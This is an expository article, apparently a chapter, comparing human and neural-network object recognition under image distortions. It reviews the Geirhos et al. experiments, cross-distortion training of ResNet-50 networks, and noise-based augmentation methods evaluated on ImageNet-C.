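On eidolons with a reach of 8 and full coherence, people averaged 75.3% and the three networks of 2017 averaged 38.3%. Geirhos and colleagues put a lot of weight on this gap, because the kind of practice people get with fog and snow can hardly explain it. This is a good argument, but people have a lifetime of experience with the peripheral vision that eidolons imitate. Even if they have never looked straight at such an image, this kind of scrambling may not be entirely new to their visual system.

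### Answering "bottle"

Accuracy doesn't show what an observer answers when the picture is too degraded to recognize. For that, Geirhos and colleagues calculated the entropy of the responses, which measures how evenly an observer's answers are spread over the 16 categories:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all answers that went to category $i$. If every category gets one sixteenth of the answers, $H$ is 4 bits, the maximum. If half the answers are "bottle" and half "dog", $H$ is 1 bit, and if every answer is "bottle", it is 0. Each category came up equally often in the tests, so someone who is always right scores 4 bits, but so does someone who guesses at random. High entropy can therefore occur with good or poor accuracy, while low entropy indicates a bias towards a few answers.

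People's answers stayed spread out even when they were mostly wrong, while the networks' answers concentrated on a single category. At a noise width of 0.35, where people were still right on 45.6% of pictures, AlexNet answered "bottle" 92.3% of the time and GoogLeNet 85.7%. VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5% of the pictures. AlexNet's entropy would be only about 0.7 bits even if its remaining answers were spread evenly. At widths of 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet had entropies close to 0 bits, which means each gave the same answer almost every time.

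The category a network chose most often depended on both the network and the distortion. In 2018, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for nearly every picture with strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" under phase noise. When a picture holds no usable information, it makes sense to guess each category about as often as it occurred in training, but the networks' most common answers did not match those frequencies. The 2018 scoring rule favoured dogs, which may have added some "dog" answers. However, VGG-16 also chose "dog" for most noisy pictures in 2017, when the single most probable ImageNet class determined the answer.

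The bias appeared well before the networks' accuracy fell to chance. The experimenters checked this by comparing people and networks at equal accuracy instead of equal noise. When both were right about 80% of the time, with little or no noise, their patterns of right and wrong answers were similar. At about 46% accuracy the patterns clearly differed, although the noise level in the networks' images was only 0.06 to 0.10. People tended to confuse similar things, and even with clean colour pictures they mistook 11.7% of cats for dogs.

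The networks also often gave their answers high probability. Geirhos and colleagues measured how widely each network spread its probabilities over the 1,000 ImageNet classes for each picture. The spread generally grew with the distortion level, as it should. But with uniform noise and eidolons, it narrowed again at some of the higher levels for all three networks, and for ResNet-152 it also narrowed under heavy blur. A program that used these probabilities to detect unreadable pictures would therefore miss some of the most distorted ones.

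### Why a higher temperature does not help

There is a simple way to make a network's answers more varied. A network turns its category scores $z_i$ into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. If the answer is always the most probable category, raising $T$ does not change it, because the categories stay in the same order. The temperature matters only if the answer is drawn at random according to the probabilities.

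Suppose a noisy picture of a cat gets a score of 4 for "bottle", 2 for "cat" and 0 for each of the other fourteen categories. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 72% for "bottle", 10% for "cat" and 1.3% for each of the others. At a temperature of 4, they are 15%, 9% and 5.4%. The higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but it shifts probability from "bottle" to other wrong categories and doesn't make "cat" more likely. On pictures where the top answer was right, the higher temperature makes the network less accurate.

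Geirhos and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50. At a noise width of 0.1, they raised the temperature until the entropy of the network's responses matched that of people's. The network's accuracy fell below 10%, compared with about 75% for people. People's responses have high entropy at that noise level mainly because people are usually right and the correct answers are evenly spread. A network that is usually wrong can only match that entropy by guessing almost at random. Lowering only the score of "bottle" is a different repair that could help if the other scores still depended on the object in the picture.

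### A few students, many trials

Three to six participants per experiment would be a tiny sample in most of psychology. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend such designs, arguing that when each person completes many trials under tight control, each is in effect a complete experiment that replicates the others. They note that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself. Studies with two or three observers are common in vision research and have held up well, because measurements are precise and people tend to differ little.

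In most of the Tübingen experiments, each person saw 160 pictures at each distortion level, 10 per category. For an accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives a 95% margin of about 8 percentage points either way. Pooling five people reduces this to about 3.5 points, if differences between the people are ignored. The 31-point gap between people and VGG-16 at a noise width of 0.1 is far outside that margin. The small advantages on contrast and phase noise are less certain at any one level, though a gap that persists over several levels is more convincing. There is little data for any single category, since five people together saw only 50 cats at each noise level.

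The Tübingen participants were students in their late teens and twenties with normal or corrected eyesight. They received 10 euros an hour or course credit, without the bonus for high accuracy that Li and colleagues later paid their participants. Older people or people with poor sight might do worse, and these data don't show how they would compare with networks.

One participant co-wrote the 2017 paper and took part in every experiment except the eidolons. Smith and Little note that this too is common in vision research. An author knows the distortions and the hypothesis, and may try harder, but that knowledge can't help much when the pictures are random and shown for 200 milliseconds. Any effect would be largest in the greyscale experiment, where the author was one of three participants. It can't explain the general result, because people also had a large advantage in the eidolon experiments,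 in which no author took part. The archive labels every trial with a participant number, so anyone can remove the author's data and recalculate.

The procedure also changed between the two rounds. In the first, people saw 256 by 256 pixel pictures, while the networks got only the central 224 by 224, about three quarters of the area. In the second, both got the whole picture, shrunk to 224 by 224, and the experimenters strengthened the mask. Both changes made the comparison less favorable to people. The gaps for uniform noise and eidolons come from the first round and may be slightly too large, which is a reason not to compare them closely with the gaps for blur or rotation. But the human advantage was also large for blur, high-pass filtering and rotation, which were all tested in the second round. When Geirhos and colleagues collected new human data for the 2021 study, they cropped the first-round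 pictures so that people and networks saw the same area, and standard ImageNet networks still generalized poorly.

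## Networks trained on one distortion and tested on another

The standard networks had not been trained on distorted pictures, so their low scores might only reflect a lack of such training. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained twenty new networks on distorted photographs, then tested each one on all the distortions, including those missing from its training. Dodge and Karam had found little transfer between noise and blur, which are opposite kinds of distortion. Two of the distortions Geirhos and colleagues used were kinds of noise that people can hardly tell apart, so transfer between them seems like an easier test.

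### Twenty networks

All twenty networks were copies of ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, one for each category, instead of the usual 1,000. Geirhos and colleagues trained them from scratch on the ImageNet photographs that fit the 16 categories, about a fifth of the full set. Some categories had many more photographs than others, so they gave each photograph in a large category less weight.

The training program distorted each photograph anew each time it was used, at a level drawn at random from those used in testing. It applied one distortion at a time, except that it also converted images with salt-and-pepper or uniform noise to greyscale and set their contrast to 30%, as in the human experiments. The experimenters left out eidolons, which took too long to generate for training on this scale, and opponent colours and equalized power spectra, which had only one version each. That left nine image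 types: colour, greyscale, low contrast, low-pass, high-pass, phase noise, rotation, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise.

The networks came in three sets. An epoch is one pass through all the training photographs.

- A1 to A9 each trained on a single image type for 100 epochs.
- B1 to B9 trained for 200 epochs on an even mix of uniform noise and one of the nine types. For B9 the other type was uniform noise again, so B9 is the same as A9 with twice the training.
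- C1 and C2 trained for 200 epochs on eight of the nine types. C1 had no uniform noise and C2 had no salt-and-pepper noise.

### How to read the results

The full results form a grid, with a column for each network and a row for each type of test image. Each distortion appears at one intermediate level. These are some of the cells, in percent correct, where chance is 6.25%:

| Tested on | People | A1: colour | A4: low-pass | A8: salt-and-pepper | A9: uniform | B1: colour and uniform | C1: all but uniform | C2: all but salt-and-pepper |
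|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, undistorted | 88.5 | 96.7 | 86.1 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Low-pass, 7 pixels | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 25.1 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Phase noise, 90 degrees | 57.4 | 23.3 | 46.6 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 30.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Uniform noise, width 0.35 | 45.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 80.3 | 84.6 | 11.0 | 71.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 20% | not tested | 6.1 | 6.2 | 79.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 78.6 | 13.6 |

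Comparing each network with A1 along a row shows whether training on one distortion helped with another, because A1 is the standard network and had no distortion training. In the low-pass row, which tests blur, A8 was trained on salt-and-pepper noise and scored 10.4%, worse than A1's 21.1%.

A1 is a slightly easy baseline to beat, because it was trained on colour pictures and every distorted test picture is greyscale. A2, which was trained on undistorted greyscale pictures, scored 24.7% on blur and 28.3% on phase noise. A gain of three or four points over A1 may therefore come only from training on greyscale pictures.

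### Better than people on the trained distortion

Eight of the nine A networks beat people on the image type they were trained on. The ninth, A8, has no human score for comparison. The margin was largest for blur, where the network scored 92.6% and people scored 49.8%, and nearly as large for low contrast, at 89.4% against 47.6%. Among the distortions, it was smallest for rotation, at 89.0% against 78.5%. So the images contained enough information to outperform people, and a ResNet-50 could learn to use it without the brain's feedback connections.

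The Tübingen networks were trained on roughly 250,000 photographs, a thousand times as many as Dodge and Karam's dog-breed networks. During 100 epochs of training, each network that specialized in one distortion saw some 20 million distorted pictures, while the people had about ten minutes of practice before each experiment. The result shows what a network can learn from a great deal of practice, rather than how well it copes with a distortion it hasn't seen before.

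On the distortions they had trained on, the networks also stopped answering "bottle" or "dog" for every image. They spread their answers almost evenly over the 16 categories, even at distortion levels where they were often wrong.

### Little help with other distortions

The A networks did much worse on other distortions than on the one they were trained on. Geirhos and colleagues describe the effect of training on one distortion as a slight improvement on a few others and harm on the rest. That description fits most of the results but understates the gains of A4, the network trained on blur. A4 scored 46.6% on phase noise, compared with 23.3% for A1, and 39.8% on images at 5% contrast, compared with 13.1% for A1. Training on greyscale images explains only a little of either gain.

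Training on one kind of distortion sometimes lowered accuracy on other images. A7, trained on rotated pictures, scored 8.3% on blurred ones, compared with 21.1% for A1. A3, trained on greyscale pictures of varying contrast, got 50.0% of ordinary colour photographs right, compared with 90.6% for A2, which was trained on greyscale pictures at full contrast. Geirhos and colleagues trained just one network of each kind, so differences of a few points may come from the random starting weights, but the differences here are much larger.

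Networks failed most strikingly when they were trained on one of the two kinds of noise and tested on the other. A9, trained on uniform noise, scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is chance level. A8, trained on salt-and-pepper noise, scored 10.2% on uniform noise.

These two networks, however, were also close to chance on undistorted colour photographs. Most of the A networks were trained on some undistorted greyscale pictures, because the training levels included zero distortion. But A8 and A9 were trained on noise-free pictures only at 30% contrast, and they seem to have become specialised for low-contrast images. On greyscale pictures, A9 got 29.0% right at 5% contrast and 9.8% at full contrast, although people find the 5% pictures far harder. A network that fails on clean photographs may fail on salt-and-pepper noise for reasons that have little to do with the difference between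 two types of noise.

The results for B1 largely resolve this worry. Half of its training pictures were undistorted colour photographs and half had uniform noise. It scored 97.9% on the first kind and 84.6% on the second, so it could recognise more than faint pictures and handled uniform noise well, but it scored only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. The grid has no matching network trained on colour photographs and salt-and-pepper noise, so C1 is the only test of the reverse direction, from salt-and-pepper to uniform noise.

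A single ResNet-50 can handle both uniform and salt-and-pepper noise if it is trained on them together. B8 was trained this way and scored 85.4% on uniform noise and 89.6% on salt-and-pepper noise.

### Two distortions, or longer training?

The B networks usually scored higher than the A networks on the distortion they shared. On high-pass pictures, for example, B5 scored 87.2% and A5 scored 78.4%. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that most of the gain came from the B networks' longer training, rather than from practice with uniform noise helping them learn other distortions, because B9 scored 89.8% on uniform noise and A9 scored 80.3%, with no second distortion involved.

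They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. B9 saw twice as many uniform-noise pictures as A9. B5 spent only half of its 200 epochs on high-pass pictures, so it saw about as many of them as A5 did in 100 epochs, and its advantage did not come from extra practice on them. A network trained for 200 epochs on half high-pass and half undistorted pictures would have shown whether the noise mattered.

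Some B networks also improved on distortions they had not trained on. The largest gain was on low contrast, where B1 scored 46.3% and A1 13.1% at 5% contrast. But every uniform-noise picture had its contrast cut to 30% first, so B1 had already trained on low-contrast pictures, and its gain isn't clear evidence that training on noise helps with other distortions. On blur and phase noise, where this problem doesn't arise, B1 scored 4.0 and 7.5 points higher than A1, though some of that gain may come from training on greyscale pictures.

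### Everything except one kind of noise

C1 and C2 were each trained on eight types of distortion to test whether varied training generalizes better than training on a single type. Both did well on the types they trained on, and on most of these they scored within a few points of the specialists. They fell furthest behind, by about 9 points, on rotation for both networks and on uniform noise for C2. Each type made up only an eighth of their training, the equivalent of 25 epochs.

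C1 scored 11.0% and C2 13.6% on the type of noise left out of their training, while specialist networks trained on those noises reached about 80%. C1 was trained on salt-and-pepper noise, the type in the set most similar to uniform noise, and on seven other image types. A8 was trained on salt-and-pepper noise alone and scored 10.2% on uniform noise, so the seven extra types added less than one percentage point.

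Geirhos and colleagues left out only the two noises in this way, and not, for example, blur or phase noise. Images with these two noises were the hardest for networks without noise training, and the gains of the blur-trained network suggest that a network might have done better on contrast or phase noise if either had been left out instead. So the C networks show that training on many distortions can fail to prepare a network for a new one, but not how often this happens.

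### Why two similar noises can differ for a network

A conference reviewer of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues found the failures unsurprising, because networks can be expected to do badly on data they weren't trained on. The reviewer was more surprised by the successes, such as how well standard networks handled greyscale pictures, and asked why networks generalize to some distortions and not to others. The paper doesn't answer this. A small calculation illustrates how two noises that look alike can still require different treatment, though it isn't direct evidence of what the Tübingen networks learned.

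Uniform noise with a width of 0.35 shifts the brightness of every pixel, typically by about 0.20. In a square of nine neighbouring pixels that all had a brightness of 0.40 in the original picture, some go up and some go down, so averaging the nine cancels much of the noise and leaves a typical error of about 0.07. Taking the median instead, which is the fifth value when the nine are sorted by brightness, leaves a larger typical error of about 0.11.

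Salt-and-pepper noise at 20% replaces about two of the nine pixels and leaves the other seven at exactly 0.40. Suppose both turn white. The average is then

$$\frac{7 \times 0.40 + 2 \times 1}{9} \approx 0.53,$$

while the median is still 0.40. The median goes wrong only if at least five of the nine pixels turn the same colour, which happens in fewer than 1 in 500 such squares. The best treatment for one noise is thus not the best for the other. A convolutional layer can compute an average in one step, because an average is just a weighted sum, whereas a median depends on the order of the values and takes more steps to approximate.

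This explains some loss of accuracy, but not a fall to chance. Averaging neighbouring pixels also reduces salt-and-pepper noise, cutting the typical error from about 0.23 to 0.08. If A9 had only learned to average, it should have coped with this noise to some extent.

A less robust strategy might fit A8's results better. At 30% contrast, the original picture contains only brightnesses between 0.35 and 0.65, so any pure black or white pixel must be noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could learn to ignore those pixels. Under uniform noise with a width of 0.35, almost no pixel is pure black or white, so this strategy would remove almost none of the noise. On ordinary full-contrast photographs it would discard real shadows and highlights, which would fit A8's 10.4% on colour pictures. This is also a guess, because Geirhos and colleagues did not examine how the networks dealt with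 noise internally.

### The missing human condition

The 2018 paper contrasts these failures with human vision, but it has no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, so its most quoted result lacks a measured human score for comparison. Geirhos and colleagues compared the two noises informally and expected people to do about equally well on both, which is likely.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) later filled part of the gap in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*. They tested 48 children and three adults on pictures with 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels replaced. Even at 35%, the adults scored far above chance. But the task was easier than the one given to the networks in 2018. The pictures were visible for 300 milliseconds instead of 200, and there was no deadline for answering. The researchers also used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in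 earlier experiments, and they don't mention reducing the contrast before adding noise. Given the adult scores, people would very likely have beaten A9's 6.2%, but we can't tell by how much.

Testing people on the same pictures would still not complete the comparison, because it would show only that people can handle both kinds of noise. The claim about networks is that learning one kind does not help with the other. To test this in people, an experiment would train one group on uniform noise alone, then compare its performance on salt-and-pepper noise with that of an untrained group. Studies of perceptual learning, in which people practise on one kind of image, come closer to this design.

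Even then, the participants would bring decades of visual experience. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this experience can't have included many of their exact distortions, and that someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognize things at a carnival parade. But television static and grainy photographs resemble both noises. If people's experience resembles the training of any of these networks, it is closer to the mixed training of C1 and C2 than to that of A8 or A9. The C networks' 11.0% and 13.6% are therefore the more relevant figures for a comparison with people.

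### How far the result reaches

The choice of test level may hide some transfer. Geirhos and colleagues report cross-distortion scores at only one level of each distortion, which for uniform noise was a width of 0.35. That level was intermediate for people, who were right on 45.6% of the pictures, but far too hard for A1, which scored 6.2%. In the 2017 experiments, standard networks had already fallen to about 46% accuracy at widths between 0.06 and 0.10. Even if training on salt-and-pepper noise had doubled the width a network could tolerate, the network might still have been near chance at 0.35. The experiment rules out human-like robustness to the other noise, but not a modest benefit at weaker levels.

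The training also included extreme noise levels. Half of the salt-and-pepper levels replaced at least 50% of the pixels, and the strongest replaced 95%. A quarter of the uniform-noise images had a noise width of 0.6 or 0.9, up to three times the brightness range of the faint images underneath. Networks trained on so many nearly unreadable images may learn methods that closely fit one type of noise.

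Adding distortions to the training images, even with eight image types, did not make a ResNet-50 trained from scratch robust to a new kind of strong noise, but this does not show that other training would also fail. In places, Geirhos and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own setting and write only that training on distorted images "may be insufficient". They also argue, correctly, that nobody can train on every distortion, because the possibilities are endless. But this rules out robustness through training only if each distortion needs its own examples, which may depend on how the training is done.

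In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training on noise did help with other distortions. They noted that the 2018 experiment used "vastly higher noise severities" than theirs. They left half of each batch clean, much as in B1's training, but used weaker noise and started from a network that could already recognize ordinary photographs.

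## Noise training that does carry over to other distortions

Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 30 to 90 epochs, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. They trained separate networks at several noise strengths and compared them on ImageNet-C. The best results came from a standard deviation of 0.5, which is strong noise on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

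### What improved

Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Gaussian noise is itself one of the 15 distortions and two others are close relatives of it, so the average over the remaining 12 is a better measure of cross-distortion generalization. It rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed, at 76.1% before and 75.9% after. These are some of the separate results, in percent correct:

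| Test distortion | Standard ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 |

The three kinds of noise account for about 60% of the overall gain. The rest comes from transfer to other distortions, though the transfer was uneven and accuracy on fog fell slightly. Rusak and colleagues chose the noise strength by its results on ImageNet-C, which slightly favors their method, but tuning a single number can't explain a gain this large.

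They also measured how much noise each network could tolerate. For each photograph, they strengthened a random noise pattern until the network gave a wrong answer, then recorded the size of the change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The median rose from 39.1 in the standard network to 74.9 in the fine-tuned one for uniform noise, and from 39.0 to 74.8 for Gaussian noise. Dividing these medians by the square root of the number of colour values, which is 150,528 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, gives the typical change per value, which rose from 0.10 to 0.19.

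The two noises probably match so closely because they have nearly the same effect on the output of a ResNet-50's first layer. Each filter in that layer computes a weighted sum of 147 colour values. A sum of many independent random numbers follows nearly the same bell-shaped curve whether the numbers are uniform or Gaussian, as long as their variance is the same and no small group of them dominates the sum. Even the standard network tolerated the two noises equally, so going from Gaussian to uniform noise is one of the easiest cases of generalization across distortions.

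Impulse noise is a harder test because it replaces colour values instead of adding to them. Accuracy on it more than doubled, although the network had never trained on it. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas and isn't one of the 15 distortions. That network was 55% accurate on Gaussian noise, almost as accurate as the network trained on Gaussian noise.

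### Training against the worst noise

Gaussian noise is only one way to disturb pixels independently. Adversarial noise training looks for the pixel noise that hurts the classifier most, and trains the classifier on it. A second, very small network called the generator produces the noise. The two networks have opposite goals:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\epsilon$$

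Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its label and $\delta$ the noise. The classifier $f$ has weights $\theta$, and the generator, with weights $\phi$, determines the noise distribution $p_\phi$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts $\phi$ to raise the average loss and $\theta$ to lower it. Clipping keeps all values between 0 and 1. The noise always has length $\epsilon$, since otherwise the generator could raise the loss just by making the noise stronger.

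The generator turns a set of random numbers at each pixel into noise at that pixel, without access to the photograph or neighbouring pixels. It can learn how often to make large and small changes, but not how to arrange them in a pattern. Ordinary adversarial training instead calculates a tiny harmful change for each image. Despite the generator's restrictions, its learned noise fooled the standard ResNet-50 at a median length of about 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

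In each training batch, half the images were clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from saved earlier generators. Including the earlier noise kept the classifier from forgetting how to handle that noise. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 48.9%, which was slightly worse than with plain Gaussian noise, to 51.1%.

Adversarial noise training raised the median tolerance for Gaussian noise from 74.8 to 136.7, but accuracy on the 12 other distortions rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%. Most of the benefit of noise training for those distortions apparently comes with the first moderate gain in noise tolerance.

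Rusak and colleagues then let one layer of the generator combine values from a 3×3 square of pixels, so that it could produce small blobs and streaks. Accuracy on snow rose to 39%, from 36% with independent pixel noise, which they attribute to the learned noise looking like snow. But accuracy on defocus blur fell from 47% to 44%, and the average over the 12 distortions fell to 47.0%. They also roughly halved the magnitude of the noise for this version, so the noise's shape may not explain all of these changes.

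### Where the results conflict

The 2020 results of Rusak and colleagues conflict with the 2018 experiments mainly on whether training on one type of noise helps with another. The 2018 network, trained on clean photographs and uniform noise, stayed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, whereas the 2020 network improved from 24% to 57% on the closely related impulse noise. Their other gains were similar. The 2018 network gained 4 to 8 points on blur and phase noise, though some of that may have come from greyscale training, and the 2020 network gained 4.8 points on distortions other than noise.

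The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Network pretrained on ImageNet |
| Clean images at full contrast | None for the noise specialists, half for one mixed network | Half |
| Noisy images | Greyscale, 30% contrast | Colour, full contrast |
| Noise strength | Eight levels | One tuned level |
| Categories | 16 | 1,000 |
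| Noise test | One strong level | Average of five levels |

A lack of clean images can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed network of 2018 had plenty of them. Pretraining probably helps. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from random weights for 120 epochs than when they fine-tuned, but they don't give the numbers. They emphasize that the noise used in 2018 was much stronger.

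### How strong was the 2018 noise?

The two studies describe noise differently, so checking this explanation takes some conversion. Uniform noise between $-w$ and $w$ has the variance

$$\frac{1}{2w}\int_{-w}^{w}u^2\,du=\frac{w^2}{3},$$

and therefore a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt3$. The 2018 pictures also had only 30% contrast, so dividing by 0.3 gives the equivalent noise at full contrast. For a width of 0.35 this gives $0.35/(\sqrt3\times0.3)\approx0.67$, ignoring clipping. Geirhos and colleagues drew these eight widths equally often in training:

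| Noise width in 2018 | Equivalent standard deviation at full contrast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 1.15 |
| 0.90 | 1.73 |

"Vastly higher" fairly describes the top two of the eight levels, but not the training as a whole. Five of the levels are weaker than the 0.5 that worked best in 2020, and the average of all eight is 0.54.

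Colour makes the difference somewhat larger. The 2020 noise was independent in the red, green and blue values of a pixel, so a network could average the three and reduce noise of 0.5 to about 0.29. Averaging wouldn't reduce the 2018 greyscale noise, which was the same in all three. After averaging, half of the 2018 levels were stronger than the 2020 noise. Clipping affected 17.2% of pixels at a width of 0.6 and reduced the typical change made by the 2020 noise from 0.5 to about 0.35. This doesn't clearly make a picture easier, because a clipped pixel loses its original value as well as some of its noise.

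The strength of the test noise probably matters more, and it may have hidden a modest benefit. The 2018 test used a width of 0.35, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.67, while the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38. The noise-trained network of 2020 misclassified half of the photographs once the typical change reached 0.19. It might therefore have done badly on the 2018 test too, although choosing among 16 categories is much easier than among 1,000.

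Noise strength alone still doesn't explain why the 2018 networks did so well on uniform noise and so badly on salt-and-pepper noise. The network trained on clean photographs and uniform noise did well at the equivalent of 0.67, but only when the noise was uniform. A direct test would be to retrain the 2018 networks with only the five weakest widths and measure their accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise at every level.

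The best training strength also depends on which distortions the network will be tested on. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) reports that when training and test images are both corrupted, accuracy at a given test level is highest if the training level is about the same. The 2020 results agree for noise but not for other distortions. A network trained on the five Gaussian strengths in ImageNet-C got 67% right on Gaussian noise, compared with 58% for the network trained only at 0.5. On the 12 other distortions, it averaged 45.2%, compared with 47.1% for the 0.5 network.

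### Weaker noise, weaker results

Two groups that included researchers at Google Brain had tried noise training in 2019, with less success. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 from random weights, adding Gaussian noise to every photograph with a standard deviation drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.4. On test photographs that the researchers distorted themselves, noise training raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%. On the published ImageNet-C files, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved as JPEGs, it raised average accuracy only from 38.8% to 42.7%. Both averages exclude Gaussian noise, and the first also excludes motion blur, snow and frost, which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues could not generate.

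On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate on uncompressed images but 10% accurate on JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference. This failure is nearly as striking as the one from 2018, and here the noise was the same kind as in training, only slightly altered by compression.

Rusak and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own recipe, fine-tuning an Inception v3 on half clean images and half images with noise of exactly 0.4. Averaging the separate scores on the JPEG files gives the following gains over each group's standard network, in percentage points:

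| Training | Three kinds of noise | Twelve other distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues: random weights, noise from 0 to 0.4 | +3.7 | +4.0 |
| Rusak and colleagues: pretrained, half clean, noise of 0.4 | +19.7 | +4.9 |

The groups got similar gains on blur, weather and digital distortions, and almost all of the difference between their results comes from compressed noise. The noise in the less successful training was weaker on average, so excessive strength can't explain the difference. The cause must be starting from a pretrained network, mixing in clean images or using one fixed strength, but Rusak and colleagues changed all three together. A network trained from random weights on noisy images may come to depend on exact properties of raw noise, which compression disturbs.

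Noise can also be too weak to help much. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) chose a maximum standard deviation of only 0.1 for a ResNet-50 to avoid losing accuracy on clean photographs. Its mean corruption error, the average error relative to AlexNet's, fell from 75.3% to 73.9%. The same measure fell from 77% to 64% with the 0.5 noise of Rusak and colleagues. With a larger ResNet-200, Lopes and colleagues got 67.5% without noise, 65.8% with noise up to 0.1 and 64.4% with noise up to 0.2.

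Their own method, Patch Gaussian, adds noise of up to 1.0 to a randomly placed square and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. The network therefore gets clean and noisy areas in the same picture, rather than clean and noisy pictures in the same batch. The ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell to 71.4%. On distortions other than noise, it fell modestly, from 76.3% to 73.6%, but clean accuracy dropped by only 0.4 points.

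### Does similarity explain the transfer?

If training helps mainly with test distortions that resemble the training images, a good ImageNet-C score may not mean general robustness. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to measure this resemblance. They took a network trained without the distortions under study and recorded the activity of its last hidden layer, the layer just before the class scores. For an image change $t$, they calculated how much it shifts this activity on average:

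$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of activity values for image $x$. Two changes count as similar if they shift the activity in similar ways, even if the pixels look different. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a test distortion is then

$$d=\min_{a}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $a$ runs over a large sample of the changes used in training, and $c$ over random versions of the test distortion.

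Suppose there are only two activity values, and motion blur shifts them by (4, 0) on average. If the training changes shift them by (0, 5), (−3, 1) and (3, 0), their distances from motion blur are about 6.4, 7.1 and 1. The minimal sample distance is the smallest of these, 1, even though the other two changes are far from motion blur. Mintun and colleagues used the minimum because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

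They tested the measure on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, by training networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine ordinary image edits. For each of 15 distortions, they calculated the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if closer combinations always have lower error. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but was only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. The resemblance between an edit and a distortion can be indirect. Training on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a photograph helped with motion blur because the overlay looks like a blur.

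Next, Mintun and colleagues built a new test from distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adapted 30 candidates from common image filters, at strengths that kept the pictures recognizable to people. They then sampled 100,000 test sets on which a standard network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They matched the difficulty because otherwise the method would have picked the most destructive filters. From these sets, they kept the ten distortions that added most to the distance from ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves, several cloud-like noises and the ripples of light seen through water.

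These are error rates in percent for ResNet-50 networks, where lower is better. AugMix trains on blends of ordinary edits such as rotations and colour changes:

| Training | ImageNet-C | New distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Adversarial noise, locally correlated | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |

The benefit of adversarial noise training shrank from 9.3 points to 3.8, and that of Patch Gaussian from 8.8 to 1.1. Much of the remaining benefit of adversarial noise training comes from one distortion, called blue noise sample, where it lowered the error from 68.6% with default training to 35.8%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this distortion resembles impulse noise and that their measure may have misjudged it. Without it, the average error is 55.9% with adversarial noise training and 56.5% with default training. The network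 trained on adversarial noise did better on two wave patterns but worse on checkerboards and two cloud-like noises. AugMix kept more of its benefit, perhaps because a broader set of edits is more likely to include something close to a new distortion.

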